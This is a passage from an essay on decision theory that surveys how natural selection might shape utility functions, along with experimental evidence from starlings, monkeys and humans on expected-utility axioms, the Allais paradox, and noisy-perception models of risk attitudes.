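They treat this as a principal-agent problem, the kind economists use to study how an employer (the principal) can get a worker (the agent) to serve the employer's interests. Here selection is the principal:

1. Selection "observes" s, the features of the environment that have stayed the same over evolutionary time, and gives the individual a utility function U.
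2. The individual observes local conditions, t, and chooses the action x with the highest expected utility.
3. The action and the true state of the environment, σ, determine its number of offspring, y.

Rayo and Robson use natural selection's choice of a utility function as a metaphor for a long process of trial and error in which individuals with better utility functions leave more descendants.

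If individuals were born knowing s, a utility function equal to y would work perfectly. So would one that depended on every local detail, assigning 1 to the best act and 0 to any other. This second function is timtyler's construction, and Rayo and Robson note that it would make the individual an automaton. They find both designs unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing that the compatibility of two parents' immune systems affects their children, although compatible mates do seem to smell good. And an animal that can draw inferences is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of built-in responses.

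They therefore concentrate on an individual that knows t but not s, and whose utility function reflects s but not t. Under certain conditions, including diminishing returns from each action, they prove that selection can still obtain the best possible action with

U = y + α(x, s)

where α is a reward or penalty attached to the action itself.

Suppose σ is the best daily amount of fat to eat, and fitness falls with the square of the error, so y = −(x − σ)². The ancestral evidence points to 10 units and the individual's own observations point to 4. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. An individual that cared only about offspring and knew only its own observations would eat 4. For this case, Rayo and Robson's utility function is

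U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)] (x − s)²

where λ is the weight that the ancestral evidence deserves. Here λ is 0.75, so the individual maximizes −(x − 4)² − 3(x − 10)², apart from a constant, and eats 8.5. At that point its own evidence implies that eating slightly more would reduce its fitness at a rate of 9 per unit, and its liking for fat adds utility at exactly the same rate. It needs no theory about why fat is good for it.

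Suppose an individual's observations have an error variance of 3 and the ancestral evidence has a variance of 1. The average squared error is then 3 for an animal that wants only offspring, 1 for one that always eats the ancestral amount, and 0.75 for one with the mixed utility function. An animal that wants food as well as offspring therefore produces more offspring than one that wants offspring alone.

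In a revised version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) argue that the strength of an evolved preference depends on how ignorant the individual is about the thing's significance, not on how much the thing contributes to fitness. This affects what an observer can infer from the strength of a desire. If λ were 0.2, the multiplier on the liking for fat would fall from 3 to 0.25, even though fat mattered just as much to survival. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because she meets so many of them. There is rarely a good reason to approach a bear, but there are many good reasons to cross a river, so selection leaves more of the decision about rivers to her judgement.

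### What the model assumes about the individual

Rayo and Robson assume that the individual in their model maximizes expected utility. They explain what the individual assigns utility to, but they don't show that selection produces expected-utility maximizers. Their argument about efficiency is a reason to expect animals to draw inferences, but an animal could do that and still violate the independence axiom. They also assume that selection maximizes expected offspring, which in Robson's earlier model is correct only if risks are independent across individuals.

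A less obvious assumption of the model is that the individual is good at drawing conclusions from its surroundings but draws none from its own cravings. Suppose it inferred from its craving for fat that fat must have been good for its ancestors. It would raise its estimate of the best amount from 4 to 8.5. But it would still have the craving, so it would count the ancestral evidence twice and eat about 9.6.

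*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) also gives relevant information to both selection and the individual, but concentrates on cases where selection can't achieve the ideal result. Its main example is that people's utilities often depend on tempting alternatives they didn't choose. A salad might be less satisfying when cake was also on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution could optimally produce such utilities, though they look dysfunctional. An observer would have to split "salad" into two outcomes, salad with cake available and salad without, as with "tea", but here she would have an independent, evolutionary reason to do so.

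### A taste for sugar in a changed environment

Suppose food becomes plentiful, the best amount of fat falls to 2, and the individual's own observations correctly indicate 2. The individual still maximizes expected utility with the same utility function as before, so it eats 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. A biologist who modelled it as maximizing offspring would predict that it eats 2.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this kind of mismatch in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), drawing on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods, but today it leads them to ice cream. Somebody deliberately trying to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she were starving, he writes, but taste buds don't adjust to serve that goal. The LessWrong page *Adaptation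 executors* suggests that if they did, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Yudkowsky concludes that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. This contrast is a little misleading, because a person executing an adaptation can still be maximizing something, just as a chess program can while executing its code. For example, she can pursue ice cream with great skill and consistency. The sugar example counts against the claim that she maximizes fitness, but not against every expected-utility model of her.

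In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle want only fitness. It would eat because it knew it had to, and would stop eating candy once candy became harmful. He argues that selection didn't produce such creatures because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No early brain could foresee that eating fat in autumn would lead to offspring the next summer, so selection attached rewards to immediate events such as a sweet taste. When human ancestors began to reason about consequences, they reasoned about how to get those rewards. Replacing the reward system with a desire for fitness would have required a far larger change.

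On this account, our many desires look like a historical compromise. Rayo and Robson think history may have determined which mechanism we have, but that it worked as well as any alternative for hunter-gatherers, so selection did not favour replacing it. The two accounts agree that the mechanism can go badly wrong in modern conditions. Rayo and Robson's most striking example is the demographic transition, in which incomes rose but fertility fell. People who wanted as many surviving descendants as possible would presumably have spent much of the extra money on raising more children.

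### Whether fitness and utility play the same role

Biologists and economists both look for the option that maximizes a quantity, which is fitness in biology and utility in economics. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, separates two claims based on this similarity. The first is that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order, and the second is that they play the same theoretical role in the two sciences. He finds the first plausible within limits. An animal that prefers what is good for it will tend to leave more offspring, so such preferences can spread, although members of a cultural species may also come to prefer whatever is popular.

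He is more doubtful about the second claim. Selection improves traits by small steps, so it can get stuck at a design that is better than its neighbours but worse than some distant alternative. The economist's agent, by contrast, compares all available actions and picks the best. This is also a problem for Rayo and Robson's metaphor, which assumes selection can produce any utility function.

Schulz also compares niche construction in biology with adaptive preferences, its apparent counterpart in economics. Both change the value of an option. Prairie dogs that face extreme temperatures could evolve a tolerance for them, but they can also construct a niche by digging tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Biologists see nothing wrong with this in principle, but most economists and philosophers are suspicious when a person who can't get what she wants stops wanting it. The difference makes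 sense because tunnels help prairie dogs leave more surviving pups, with fitness measured as before, whereas the person's utility rises only because the preferences used to measure it have changed.

Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, holds that fitness models and economic models use similar mathematics but differ in what is maximized and in the mechanisms that fit actions to goals. He thinks economists lose explanatory power when they add a society's norms to people's utility functions. For example, a strong preference for sons can't explain why parents in parts of East Asia favour sons, even if we have independent evidence of that preference, because the preference is what we wanted to explain. Deriving a preference from selection would at least explain where it came from.

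Sterelny suggests that fitness models suit the small foraging societies of the distant past, where people planned for hours or days. He suggests that economic models suit later, more complex societies, where people invest in education and pensions that benefit them decades later. If he is right, the biological argument for assuming that people maximise a particular quantity is weakest in the societies that economists mostly study.

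### Which social preferences can evolve

An individual that wants to have as many offspring as possible can end up with fewer than one that wants something else. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) surveys models in which individuals inherit preferences, act on them, and reproduce according to the results.

In one example, pairs of individuals fish in a shared lake. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first has a fitness of

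w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

Two fitness-maximizers who fish together each choose an effort of 4 and get a fitness of 16. Suppose a spiteful mutant maximizes its own fitness minus half of its partner's, and partners can see each other's preferences. The mutant fishes harder, at 4.52. Its partner knows this and reduces its effort to 3.87, because fishing is less rewarding when the other takes more. Because the partner cuts back, the mutant gets about 16.02, while the partner gets 14.98. While mutants are rare, fitness-maximizers nearly always meet one another and average about 16, so the mutants spread.

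Among preferences that put a fixed weight on the partner's fitness, the only stable weight in this game is −0.2. Members of a population with that weight get about 15.6 each, less than the fitness-maximizers they would replace. If each player's effort instead made the other's more productive, so that the term −y/2 became +y/2, the stable weight would be one third, which is mildly altruistic. An altruist works harder, and this encourages its partner to work harder too.

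The result changes if preferences are hidden, because a partner can't respond to preferences it can't see. Alger reports that in a large population of unrelated individuals, fitness-maximizers can then resist mutants with almost any other preferences. The exceptions are mutants she calls behavioural alikes. Selection can't remove them because their preferences are compatible with the same choices, as with the two squirrels.

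With hidden preferences and relatedness r, the stable preferences are those of *Homo moralis*, who maximizes

(1 − r) · w(x, y) + r · w(x, x)

The second term is what the individual would get if its partner did the same. Alger compares this to Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The whole expression is the quantity Grafen suggested in 1979.

*Homo moralis* can behave differently from an altruist. Suppose two hunters with a relatedness of 0.5 can each catch a hare, worth 1, or try for a stag, worth 3 to each if both try and nothing to anyone who tries alone. In a population that hunts only hares, an altruist who gives half weight to its partner's payoff will hunt hares too, since trying for a stag would lose it a hare and gain its partner nothing. *Homo moralis* evaluates an action as if its partner would do the same with probability 0.5, so it values trying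 for the stag at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and goes after it. A rare mutant that hunts stags meets another stag hunter half the time, so it also averages 1.5, more than the 1 that hare hunters get, and can invade the altruists' population.

These results depend on what individuals can observe about one another, which a biologist could investigate. But like Rayo and Robson's model, they assume that each individual successfully maximizes the preferences it inherits.

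### Choices that only look inconsistent

Experiments on animals can test that assumption if the experimenter describes the options in terms of what matters to the animal. Suppose a small bird will die overnight unless it has 10 units of energy at dusk. It can have 5 units for certain or an even chance of 10 or nothing. With reserves of 4, it should gamble, because the certain meal would leave it with only 9. With reserves of 6, it should take the certain meal. The bird maximizes its chance of survival in both cases, but an observer who recorded only the food would think its preferences had changed.

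In 2004 Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik reported a similar result in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. Differences in hunger made their starlings' preferences between food sources seem to depend on what else was on offer. An experimenter can check this explanation independently of the choices by controlling how much the birds eat.

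Selection may even favour choices that go round in a circle. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed this in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), using a model in which the food available now is a clue to what will be available soon. The idea is easy to reproduce with three foods:

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
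| C | 5 | 1 |

An animal can't look for other food while it is eating. Suppose A and C occur together only in rich places, where an animal can gain 1 unit a minute elsewhere, while the other pairs occur in poor places, where it can gain 0.5. In a poor place, A is worth 12 − 10 × 0.5 = 7, B is worth 5.5 and C is worth 4.5, so the animal takes A over B and B over C. In a rich place, A is worth 2 and C is worth 4, so it takes C over A. These choices violate transitivity if we describe them as choices between foods, yet they maximize the animal's intake. To find the consistent preference behind them, we have to know what the animal infers from each pair of foods about how rich the place is.

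### Monkeys and the axioms

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues at Cambridge have tested the axioms of expected utility on rhesus monkeys, which can make hundreds of choices a day for real rewards. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) found that monkeys' choices complied with the continuity axiom. The introduction to *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* lists other signs of orderly choice, including a preference for gambles that stochastically dominate their alternatives.

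The independence axiom was harder for monkeys to satisfy. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, trained three male monkeys in more than 10,000 trials to read a display in which the height of a line showed an amount of liquid (0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml) and its length showed the probability of getting it. The monkeys then chose between gambles with a joystick and received the outcome of the gamble they chose.

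One test multiplied the chances of winning in both options by the same factor. For example, a monkey might choose between a sure 0.25 ml and a 70% chance of 0.5 ml, and then between a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 35% chance of 0.5 ml. Another test shifted the same probability from the middle amount to nothing in both gambles. Under the independence axiom, neither change should reverse a preference.

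Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues looked for reversals of preference and for smaller changes. Their measure of change equals half the difference between how often a monkey chose the safer option before and after they altered the gambles. If it chose the safer option 80% of the time before and 60% after, the measure is 0.1, although the monkey still prefers the safer option. Reversals were relatively rare, perhaps because the monkeys had so much experience, but the smaller changes were substantial and comparable in frequency and strength to those in people.

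Smaller changes in preference are weaker evidence against expected utility than reversals are. Halving the chances of winning also halves the difference in expected utility between the gambles, so a monkey that sometimes makes mistakes may choose more evenly without violating the independence axiom. But Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues also fitted competing models to the choices, and cumulative prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities, fitted better than expected utility. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) compared violations of independence in the two species and again found their risky choices comparable.

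As with the rats that violated independence, the similarity doesn't show whether selection favoured the violations. The violations also don't count against Grafen's results, since monkeys in the wild never choose between exact probabilities on a screen. They are more of a problem for Rayo and Robson, because in their account selection can produce the best action only if the individual combines probabilities and utilities correctly.

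Other experiments examine the proximate mechanism more directly. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, two macaques chose between bundles of two liquids in varying amounts. Signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, followed the monkeys' indifference curves, which connect the bundles that an animal finds equally good. This is evidence that something in the brain tracks the value of a bundle as a whole, but it isn't evidence for or against independence, which concerns gambles.

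Rayo and Robson apply their model to an experiment on fear. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found that monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes but readily learn it by watching another monkey act afraid. Teaching them to fear flowers this way is much harder. In the model, an individual with precise ancestral evidence departs from its inherited inclination only when its local evidence is strong, so an observer learns more from seeing it do so. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise as each monkey's own, the observer should change its action by 0.8 units for each unit of change in the other monkey's action, compared with 0.5 units if the ancestral evidence is worthless. But precise ancestral evidence about snakes should also produce some inborn fear of them, and the monkeys had none.

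### From fitness to motives

A biologist can often model an animal's behaviour without knowing its motives if the animal is in the environment where it evolved. If selection has had enough time and Grafen's assumptions roughly hold, a squirrel that likes burying nuts and a squirrel that wants descendants will do the same things, so one as-if model covers both. The justification for that model doesn't extend to a utility function for what the animal wants, because many different utility functions would have produced the same behaviour.

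Natural selection gives us reason to expect an animal to want things that were correlated with having offspring in its evolutionary past, and to want them more strongly when it couldn't have learned their importance for itself. We can test these guesses by changing the animal's hunger, its information or the foods on offer. Most of the evidence about the animal's preferences comes from these tests. The case for the expected-utility *form* depends on them almost entirely, because models of evolved preferences assume that form.

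Such guesses are less secure for people than for starlings. A biologist can watch starlings in the wild and count their young, but nobody recorded how much fat our ancestors ate or how many of their children survived, so the value of 10 in the example would be a conjecture. An economist would predict how much fat a household will buy more accurately from its past purchases than from that conjecture.

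## What is known of how people choose, and whether it yields expected utility

To learn what a household prefers, economists usually start with its choices. The best-known evidence that people violate the axioms of expected utility comes from two questions that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### Allais's two questions

In the first question, a person chooses between

- A: 100 million francs for certain
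- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing

In the second, she chooses between

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain fortune for a better one, but if they will probably get nothing either way, they choose the larger prize.

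No utility function fits both answers. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning 500 million a utility of 1 and winning 100 million a utility of v. Choosing A means that v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so 0.11v > 0.10, but choosing D means that 0.10 > 0.11v.

To see how this violates the independence axiom, let G be a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. The four options are then:

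| | With probability 11% | With probability 89% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | G | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | nothing |
| D | G | nothing |

Within each question, the two options differ only in the 11% column. By independence, someone who prefers 100 million to G must choose A and C, and someone who prefers G must choose B and D.

We could remove the contradiction by treating "nothing" as two different outcomes, since getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune might feel worse than simply getting nothing. As with the split between kinds of tea, this helps only if we have evidence other than the choices themselves that people care about the difference.

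### How robust the violations are

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the largest one, and when experimenters describe each lottery as a simple list of probabilities instead of in stages. Under some other conditions, the opposite pattern, B and C, is more likely. That pattern also violates independence, so the paradox's fragility does not by itself support expected utility.

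A harder problem is that people make mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 80% of their subjects preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice only divides each chance of winning by four, so the independence axiom implies that nobody's preference should change. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, which also goes back to Allais.

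Suppose a woman's utilities slightly favour the sure 3,000, but she compares the options with a random error whose standard deviation equals the difference in their expected utilities. She chooses the sure sum 84% of the time. In the second pair, the difference is only a quarter as large, so she chooses the smaller prize 60% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will switch from the safer option to the riskier one in 34% of experiments and the other way in 10%. An experimenter comparing these figures would see a strong common-ratio effect, although her underlying preferences satisfy independence. The same difficulty arose with the monkeys that chose more evenly when experimenters reduced their chances of winning.

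McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues therefore used valuations, asking how large the riskier prize would have to be for the two options to be equally good. Independence requires the same answer for both pairs. They found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuation tests are themselves biased when choices are partly random. They propose a stricter test based on pairs of choices and prove that it is unbiased under the common models of random choice. Applying it to existing data, they find that the effect is highly prevalent.

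The example gives some support to their side. Random errors can bring the woman's choices closer to an even split, but can't make her choose the riskier option more than half the time. Such errors alone can't easily explain why Kahneman and Tversky's subjects went from a large majority for the safer option to a large majority for the riskier one.

### Dividing money between two accounts

Economists can also test many of one person's choices together. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, asked subjects to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The subjects came from 1,182 Dutch households, according to an early summary of the study, *Who is rational?* (2011). In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a new budget line, which determined how many tokens a subject had to give up in one account to add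 one to the other.

Suppose one budget allows up to 100 blue tokens or 50 red ones, or any mixture in between, while another allows up to 50 blue or 100 red. A subject chooses 20 blue and 40 red from the first budget, and 40 blue and 20 red from the second. Her second choice would have used only 40/100 + 20/50 = 80% of the first budget, and her first choice would have used only 80% of the second. Each time, she could have had the other combination plus more tokens, so no utility function that increases with the number of tokens can reproduce her choices. Economists measure the inconsistency by how far they must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears, which here is to 80%.

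Choi and colleagues found that consistency varied markedly within and between social groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. They regard consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions, but we can't conclude from the association alone that better decisions made anyone richer.

A subject can pass this test and still violate expected utility. Someone who always puts everything into the blue account acts as if maximizing the number of blue tokens, so her choices are perfectly consistent. But if both accounts are equally likely to pay out, then on the line that allows 50 blue or 100 red, she takes an even chance of 50 tokens over an even chance of 100. Her choice has the higher expected utility only if she prefers 50 tokens to 100.

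Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a test of the stronger claim. They list the amounts that appear in a subject's choices and look for utilities for those amounts that make each chosen combination at least as good as every affordable combination of amounts on the list. If such utilities exist, they can be extended to all other amounts. The person who always chooses blue fails the test, because no increasing utility function fits her choice of 50 over 100. The test doesn't require subjects to dislike risk, and it also measures how badly a subject violates expected utility or a rival such as rank-dependent utility.

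If a person passes, we are in the same position as the observer of the gambler who had always bet with £100. We have utilities that fit the record, but don't know what she will do if she is tired, hurried or faced with much larger sums.

### Accumulating evidence until one option is ahead

To predict what people will choose in such new conditions, we need to know how they choose. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed an influential account, decision field theory, in 1993. In this account, a person considering a gamble attends first to one possible outcome and then to another. At each moment, she compares how the options would fare under the outcome she has in mind and adds the result to a running total. She chooses when the total favours one option by a large enough margin.

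In a simplified version, each comparison favours a gamble with probability 55% and a sure sum with probability 45%. If she chooses as soon as one option is k comparisons ahead, the probability that she takes the gamble is

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)^k)

With a required lead of 1, she takes the gamble 55% of the time. A lead of 5 raises this to 73% and takes 23 comparisons on average, while a lead of 10 raises it to 88% and takes 76. The theory therefore predicts how long a decision takes as well as which option the person chooses. Experimenters can test it by timing their subjects or hurrying them.

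Under certain conditions, adding up comparisons until one option has a large enough lead yields expected utility. Suppose the person attends to each outcome in proportion to its probability, and each comparison adds the difference in utility between the options to a running total. The average addition is then the difference between the options' expected utilities. If she requires a large enough lead before choosing, she almost always chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

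A small departure from these conditions can produce Allais's pattern. Let 100 million francs have a utility of 0.9, so that expected utility slightly favours B and D. In the first question, B is better than A by 0.1 with probability 10% and worse by 0.9 with probability 1%, for an average advantage of 0.001. But if the thought of getting nothing holds her attention 3% of the time instead of 1%, the average becomes 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017, and she chooses A. In the second question, she will probably get nothing whichever option she takes, and if no outcome attracts extra attention, she chooses D. This example isn't evidence that people reason this way, but a psychologist could investigate whether they do by tracking where they look.

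Under accumulation, the rate of mistakes also depends on how much the comparisons between options vary. Suppose one gamble is better than a sure sum by 10 units of utility whatever happens, while another is better by 60 if a coin lands heads and worse by 40 if it lands tails. Both are better by 10 on average. In the first case, every comparison favours the gamble, so the person can't choose the sure sum by mistake. In the second, she will sometimes choose the sure sum after thinking about tails too often. A model that adds the same random error to every expected utility gives the same rate of mistakes in both cases.

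### Value signals that depend on the other options

Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher proposed in 2013 that the brain rescales an option's value according to the other options available, much as the visual system adjusts to the overall brightness of a scene. In their account, which they called normalization, the brain's signal for an option is its value divided by a quantity that grows with the total value of all the options.

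For example, suppose the signal for an option worth V is 100 × V / (10 + the total value on offer). For two snacks worth 40 and 30, the signals are 50 and 37.5, a difference of 12.5. Adding a third snack worth 20 lowers the first two signals to 40 and 30, a difference of 10. If the comparison has a random error of 10, a person prefers the first snack to the second 89% of the time before the third is added and 84% of the time after.

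The division affects all the options equally, so it doesn't change their order. It changes choices only because random errors matter more when the signals are closer together. An expected-utility model with fixed utilities and a fixed amount of random error predicts no change in how the first two snacks compare. The effect doesn't bear directly on von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries, not adding options to a menu.

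Louie and colleagues reported that the more valuable a third option was, the worse both monkeys and people were at distinguishing the best two. But in 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues reported that they couldn't reproduce the effect in people in two preregistered experiments, one of which was a direct replication. Neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain uses normalization in vision, but it is much less certain that normalization affects people's choices between goods in this way.

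### Noisy perception of amounts

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, place the problem earlier in the process, in a person's sense of how large the sums are. When people judge at a glance which of two clouds contains more dots, their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers, not the difference. They have trouble telling 100 dots from 105, but not 10 from 15. Similarly, the time people take to say which of two written numerals is larger depends on how far apart they are on a roughly logarithmic scale.

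In the model, someone chooses between a sure sum C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing:

1. Each amount produces a mental signal, which equals the amount's logarithm plus a random error with variance ν².
2. She has a general idea of what sums she is likely to meet. Their logarithms have a mean of μ and a variance of σ².
3. She combines the signal with this background knowledge, so her estimate of the logarithm moves only a fraction β of the way from μ to the signal, where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).
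4. She takes the gamble if p times her estimate of X exceeds her estimate of C.

The weighting resembles the one in Rayo and Robson's model, where an animal combines its own observations with ancestral evidence about fat. In both cases, the weighting is the best possible use of imperfect information. The person wants only to have as much money as possible on average, so her utility is linear in money.

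She will nevertheless seem to dislike risk. She takes the gamble exactly half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

If β = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the ratio is 2^1.25 ≈ 2.38. Suppose the sure sum is $10 and the gamble's prize is $23.78. The logarithms of these amounts differ by 0.866, but in her estimates the difference shrinks to 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.693, the logarithm of 2. So on average the prize seems to her about twice the sure sum, which is just enough to make up for the 50% chance of getting nothing.

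Someone who perceives amounts perfectly and has a utility of x^0.8 is indifferent when 0.5 × X^0.8 = C^0.8, which again gives X/C = 2.38. The two formulas give the same ratio for every probability, so we can't tell from points of indifference alone whether a person values each additional dollar less than the last or perceives sums imprecisely.

The perceptual account has an advantage for small bets, where people often demand substantially more than a fair prize. A woman with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would prefer an even chance of X to a sure $10 as long as X was more than $20.002. She would demand $23.78 only if her total wealth were about $26. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly asked a subject whether he would pay 5 cents for an even chance of various prizes. He was equally likely to accept or refuse when the prize was about 10.7 cents, 7%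 more than the fair amount. Khaw and colleagues fit his choices well with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, for which the formula gives about 10.5 cents.

An economist could also explain such choices by assuming that people apply a curved utility function to each gain separately, ignoring their other wealth. Khaw and colleagues object that this assumption does not explain the curvature, which they attribute to people trying to make good decisions with imprecise perceptions.

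Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University, each of whom made several hundred choices between a sure sum and a gamble. The gamble always had a 58% chance of paying out. The sure sum ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. They avoided round numbers so that the students would rely on intuition instead of arithmetic.

In the model, only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so doubling both should leave the frequency of gambling unchanged, and this was nearly true. In the pooled data, the evidence favoured a single curve over separate curves for each sure sum by a factor of more than 400,000. The model also fitted better than standard ones that combine a curved utility function with random errors. The main exception was the largest sure sum, where the students gambled less often than predicted when the prize was high.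 Khaw and colleagues suggest that the students may have thought such large payments unlikely.

### When precision changes

The model with noisy perception and the utility x^0.8 give different predictions once perception becomes more or less precise. With β = 0.8, the standard deviation of the noise, ν, is half of σ. If we hold σ fixed and vary the noise, the prize that a 50% chance must offer, as a multiple of the sure sum, is:

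| Noise | β | Noisy perception | Utility x^0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ/4 | 0.94 | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| σ/2 | 0.80 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| σ | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.38 |

Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore predict that distraction will make a person more cautious, while someone who has only the fitted utility function would have to say that her tastes had changed. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Holger Gerhardt and colleagues in which an additional mental task made people seem more averse to risk. They also cite work by Miguel Garcia and colleagues, who found that people who judge numbers less precisely choose more randomly and take fewer risks.

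The two accounts also differ about losses. At β = 0.8, the person usually prefers a sure $10 to an even chance of winning $22, because $22 is less than $23.78. If we turn the gains into losses, she underestimates the larger loss in the same way, so she usually prefers an even chance of losing $22 to a sure loss of $10. Experiments often find this reversal. The function x^0.8 doesn't cover losses, and extending it to them would require a separate assumption.

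Other predictions require more knowledge of the mechanism than anyone has. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that people choose less randomly when the sums in an experiment cover a narrower range. In the basic model, the randomness depends only on ν, so narrowing the range should leave it unchanged and, by lowering σ, make people more averse to risk. To explain the finding, we have to assume that the brain represents amounts more precisely when they vary less. But if ν falls in proportion to σ, β stays the same, and so does the prize that people demand. We can't predict people's attitude to risk in a new range of sums without knowing how quickly and how fully their perception adapts to it.

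The model also doesn't apply to every choice. Nobody offered a choice between $20 and $22 takes the $20 because of noisy perception, and numerate adults can calculate expected values exactly if they try. Results for larger sums are mixed. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, making hypothetical prizes up to 90 times larger hardly changed people's choices, but larger stakes made people more cautious when the money was real.

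### Noise in probabilities

Noisy perception of amounts can't explain the common-ratio effect on its own. Say a person chooses between winning X with probability p and getting C for sure. If we multiply both probabilities by q, she compares q × p times her estimate of X with q times her estimate of C. The q cancels, so she chooses the option that pays X as often as before.

Imprecise perception of *probabilities* could explain why most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Suppose someone perceives certainty correctly but shrinks all other odds of winning towards even by raising them to the power 0.7. She treats an 80% chance as 72.5%, a 25% chance as 31.7% and a 20% chance as 27.5%. With linear utility, the 80% chance of 4,000 seems worth 2,901 to her, so she takes the sure 3,000. But the 20%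 chance of 4,000 seems worth 1,099 and the 25% chance of 3,000 only 950, so she chooses the larger prize.

In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) developed a more general model of this type. They derive the distortions in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, from noise that matches people's errors in judging amounts and probabilities in other tasks. Their model also explains why attitudes to risk should depend more on the size of the stakes when people price a lottery than when they choose between two options. Preferences measured in only one of these ways would therefore reflect the task as well as the person.

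### Oprea's riskless lotteries

If noise or difficulty makes people appear to have unusual attitudes to risk, similar behaviour should occur in difficult tasks with no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the subject received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the subject received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain.

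He asked each subject to value 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, in random order. For most of these, the subject went down a list of sure amounts that increased in steps of $1 and marked where she began to prefer the money to the boxes. Of the experiment's 673 participants, 184 took part in the main version.

In the lotteries, subjects showed the familiar pattern of overvaluing a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervaluing a 90% chance. They put too high a cost on unlikely losses and too low a cost on likely ones. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this pattern to the way people weight probabilities. Subjects also showed loss aversion, the tendency to refuse gambles that might lose money unless the possible gains are much larger.

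The mirrors produced almost the same results as the lotteries, although they involved no risk and any departure from the average cost the subject money. Errors in valuing small and large chances were 97% as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Across subjects, deviations in the lotteries and mirrors had a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern came purely from attitudes to risk, everybody should show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, but only 14% of people did.

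Oprea concludes that many apparent preferences about risk are systematic mistakes in combining many pieces of information into a single value. If so, an economist who fits a utility or weighting function to such choices would be describing how people simplify a difficult calculation. The economist would still need a way to infer from those mistakes what people wanted.

### The 2025 reanalysis

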